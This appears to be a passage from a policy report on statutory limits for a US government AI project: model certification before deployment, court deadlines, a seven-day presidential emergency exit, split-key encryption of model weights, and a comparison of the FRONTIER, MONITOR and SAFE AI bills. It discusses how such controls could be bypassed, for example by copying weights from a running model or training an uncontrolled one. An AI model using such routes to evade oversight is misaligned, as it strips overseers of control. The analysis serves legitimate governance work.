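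### A lawsuit with a deadline

A statutory right to sue works only if the plaintiff has a real injury. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let any member of Congress challenge it, but in *Raines v. Byrd* the Supreme Court threw out the members' case because the Act had not injured them personally. A duty to publish information is more promising. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue because they could not get information that they said a campaign finance law entitled them to. If the safety statute required a public register of certificates, an evaluator or journalist might sue over a missing entry. The government would want an exception for secret models, but the statute could still give the right to evaluators with clearances in those cases.

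Congress should name the court and state what the judge must do. Judges do not always stop an activity after finding it unlawful. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without a pollution permit. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could let the training continue while the Navy applied for one. In the snail darter case, the Court did require the activity to stop, because it thought the Endangered Species Act left judges no choice. For condition A, the statute should provide that the court "shall" order use of the model to stop.

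A general instruction to hurry isn't enough. Congress told the courts to expedite challenges to its 2002 campaign finance law, but the Supreme Court didn't decide them until December 2003. The Prison Litigation Reform Act has a stronger mechanism. When a prison asks a judge to end an old court order about its conditions, the Act automatically suspends the order if the judge has not ruled within 30 days, or 90 with an extension. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Miller v. French* (2000). Under a similar rule, an uncertified model would have to go offline if the court had not ruled in time. The government ordinarily benefits from delay, but this rule would make it want a quick decision.

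The government could still end the case by invoking the state secrets privilege. The surveillance law lets judges examine secret evidence in private, but the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) that this provision, which does not mention the privilege, did not displace it. A safety statute would have to name the privilege and require the judge to read the evidence in private. The government might reply that part of the privilege comes from the Constitution, in which case Congress could not remove all of it.

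### Controls that need two bodies

Engineers can make a violation harder to carry out. American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from the late 1950s had two keys, one for a British officer and one for an American, so neither country could launch them alone. A project could protect a model's weights similarly by encrypting them and splitting the key. The project would keep a random string of digits and the board would keep the key combined with that string, so decrypting the weights would require both parts.

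For condition C, the computers in a training cluster could require a new digital permission from the board every few days. An empty board can't issue one, so a president who fired all its members would stop the training run instead of freeing it from the condition.

Congress cannot give the second part to an official it can dismiss, such as the head of the Government Accountability Office, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars such officials from executing the law. If the president can dismiss the board, he may be able to get its part by appointing replacements who will hand it over. A court might be safer, since judges already approve wiretaps and do not answer to the president.

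Encryption only protects stored copies of the weights. The weights have to be readable while the model is running, so engineers testing it could copy them, and the president could order the engineers to do so. The project could also train another model without the control. And soldiers may disable a safeguard they think will slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies.

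### Sample text for condition A

A short version of condition A with most of these clauses could read:

> 1. No one may deploy a model that the project has trained, including inside the government, unless the board has certified that model for that use.
> 2. No other law permits a deployment that paragraph 1 forbids. This includes the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the National Emergencies Act, Public Law 85-804, section 2808 of title 10, every other power that an emergency makes available, and any later law that does not name this section.
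> 3. The president may permit one deployment for up to seven days if he personally finds, in writing and in advance, that it is necessary to stop an attack on the United States that has begun or that he expects within seven days, and that no certified model can do this. The model must stay on servers where the project can switch it off. The finding must reach the board and the leaders of both parties in each house within 12 hours. Only a new law may extend the seven days, and the president may not make a second finding about the same threat.
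> 4. No one may use money, computing power or anything else of value, from any source, for a deployment that this section forbids. No order or contract protects a person from liability for such a deployment, and no agency may pay that person's penalty.
> 5. Any evaluator working with the project, and anyone the model harms, may sue in the federal district court in Washington. If the court finds a breach, it must order the use to stop. If the court has not ruled within 14 days, any use that the board has not confirmed as certified must stop until the court rules.

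Paragraph 1 applies no matter how few people use the model. The 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that the requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. Fifty intelligence analysts could use a very powerful model without triggering the assessment.

In the table below, "holds" means the president would have no good statutory argument for deploying the model. "Delays" means the clause slows or limits deployment, and "fails" means the clause would not prevent deployment.

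| Route | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPA order | Holds | Paragraph 2 names the Act, and paragraph 4 removes the company's protection |
| National emergency declaration | Holds | Paragraph 2 covers every power the declaration makes available |
| IEEPA | Holds | The president can exclude foreign evaluators, but the board must still certify the model |
| Public Law 85-804 | Holds | The agency can change its contract but not the rule on deployment |
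| Section 2808 | Holds | The Pentagon can build the data centre but cannot deploy an uncertified model in it |
| Wartime plant seizure | Holds | The government must obey paragraph 1 once it runs the plant |
| False or exaggerated finding | Delays | The president gets seven days, and Congress learns of it within 12 hours |
| New board members | Delays | The president has to find willing candidates and, if Congress requires it, get the Senate to confirm them |
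| Vague later law, such as a force authorisation | Probably holds | The law does not name the section, though the OLC may say that it need not |
| Later law that clearly permits the deployment | Fails | One Congress cannot bind the next |
| Claim of constitutional power | Delays or fails | A court may reject the claim, but perhaps not in time |
| Secret non-compliance | Fails | Nobody can sue or object until someone finds out |

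In the earlier example, a rival is three weeks from attacking American networks. Paragraph 3 covers only attacks the president expects within seven days, so for the first two weeks he would have to ask the board to certify a narrow defensive use or ask Congress for an exception. In the third week he could sign a finding and deploy the model for seven days.

Seven days before an expected attack may be too late to act, since finding and repairing weak points in the networks could take longer. Congress could let the president act up to 21 days before, but predictions are less reliable that far ahead, and a president could use the exit much more often. A better compromise may be to keep the seven-day limit and require the board to decide within 72 hours whether to certify a narrow defensive use.

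No wording can settle the president's constitutional claim, but paragraph 3 weakens it by letting him respond at once to an attack. His lawyers could no longer argue that the statute leaves the country defenceless, and would have to argue that seven days is too short a time for him to act without Congress.

Congress could also discourage the president from making that claim by providing that the project loses its authority to deploy any model if a court strikes down condition A. Congress rarely writes such clauses, and a judge could avoid triggering this one by ruling that the condition was invalid only for the attack in question.

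### Three AI bills in Congress

Congress is considering three main proposals on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

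The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention no waiver clause in any of the bills, but their comparison is short and could easily have left one out.

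The emergency powers they do describe are for stopping models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, refers to "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, but most other rules would take 18 months to start.

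The original FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. It lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a fresh finding. Congress receives every order. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress could reuse most of these steps for condition A's exit, with a much shorter deadline. No federal statute yet limits an order to deploy a dangerous model, which is odd given how carefully this bill limits an order to stop one.

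The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its original form, would do little to restrain a state AI project. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, so an agency that used its own model internally would not be deploying it. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Without condition A, that exclusion could cover almost anything the project did. Condition A would make an uncertified deployment unlawful, so the exclusion would not cover it.

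The bill could even weaken condition C. Its emergency section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill after creating the certification board, the president could argue that only the Commerce Secretary, who works for him, could halt a dangerous training run. The board would answer that the bill regulates private developers and does not name condition C. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to the bill that preserves the board's powers.

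The SAFE AI and MONITOR acts also focus on companies. A contractor running a state project might fall under them, but a government-owned laboratory might not. Leaving out the government's own project would have the same effect as an unlimited waiver clause but attract less attention.

All three proposals will need a fresh start in January 2027, because unfinished bills die when a new Congress begins.

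### Whether such a law could pass, and whether a president would obey it

The main political objection to tight drafting is that a president would veto the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' new majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican senators. Even milder bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor. A looser law might therefore be better than none.

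Congress could avoid a veto by putting the conditions in the bill that funds the project. Bush accepted the nuclear test limits because they came with money he wanted, and a president who wanted a state AI project would need Congress to fund it. Congress could also use the defense bill, which it passes every year and has used before to restrict the executive, but a clause in an annual bill is easier to remove the following year.

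The other objection is that a strict law makes defiance more likely. Truman skipped the DPA's seizure procedure because it was slow, and George W. Bush bypassed a surveillance law that already had an emergency exception. In a January 2026 memo on AI, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

A loose emergency clause would avoid open defiance mostly by making the same deployment legal. If a president can suspend condition A by citing any emergency, he has no reason to break the law, but the public is no safer. The complaint that an emergency exit is too slow is fair when the exit takes weeks, but much weaker when the president can sign a finding and act within the hour. The surveillance law's emergency exit was slower than that, because the attorney general had to conclude in advance that each case met the legal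 standard.

A strict law also changes the legal advice the president's subordinates get. Government lawyers can approve a doubtful reading of a vague statute without much personal risk. With the sample text in force, they would have to tell staff that the Constitution overrides an explicit ban in order to approve a violation. Some would refuse, as the Justice Department's leaders did in 2004.

If Congress had to bargain, it could give up the two-key controls first, because they are the least proven and might block a lawful emergency use. It could also let the exit last 14 days instead of seven. It should keep the exclusivity clause and the 12-hour notice. The clause constrains only a president who wants to override the condition, and without the notice Congress might not learn of an emergency deployment until the exit had expired.
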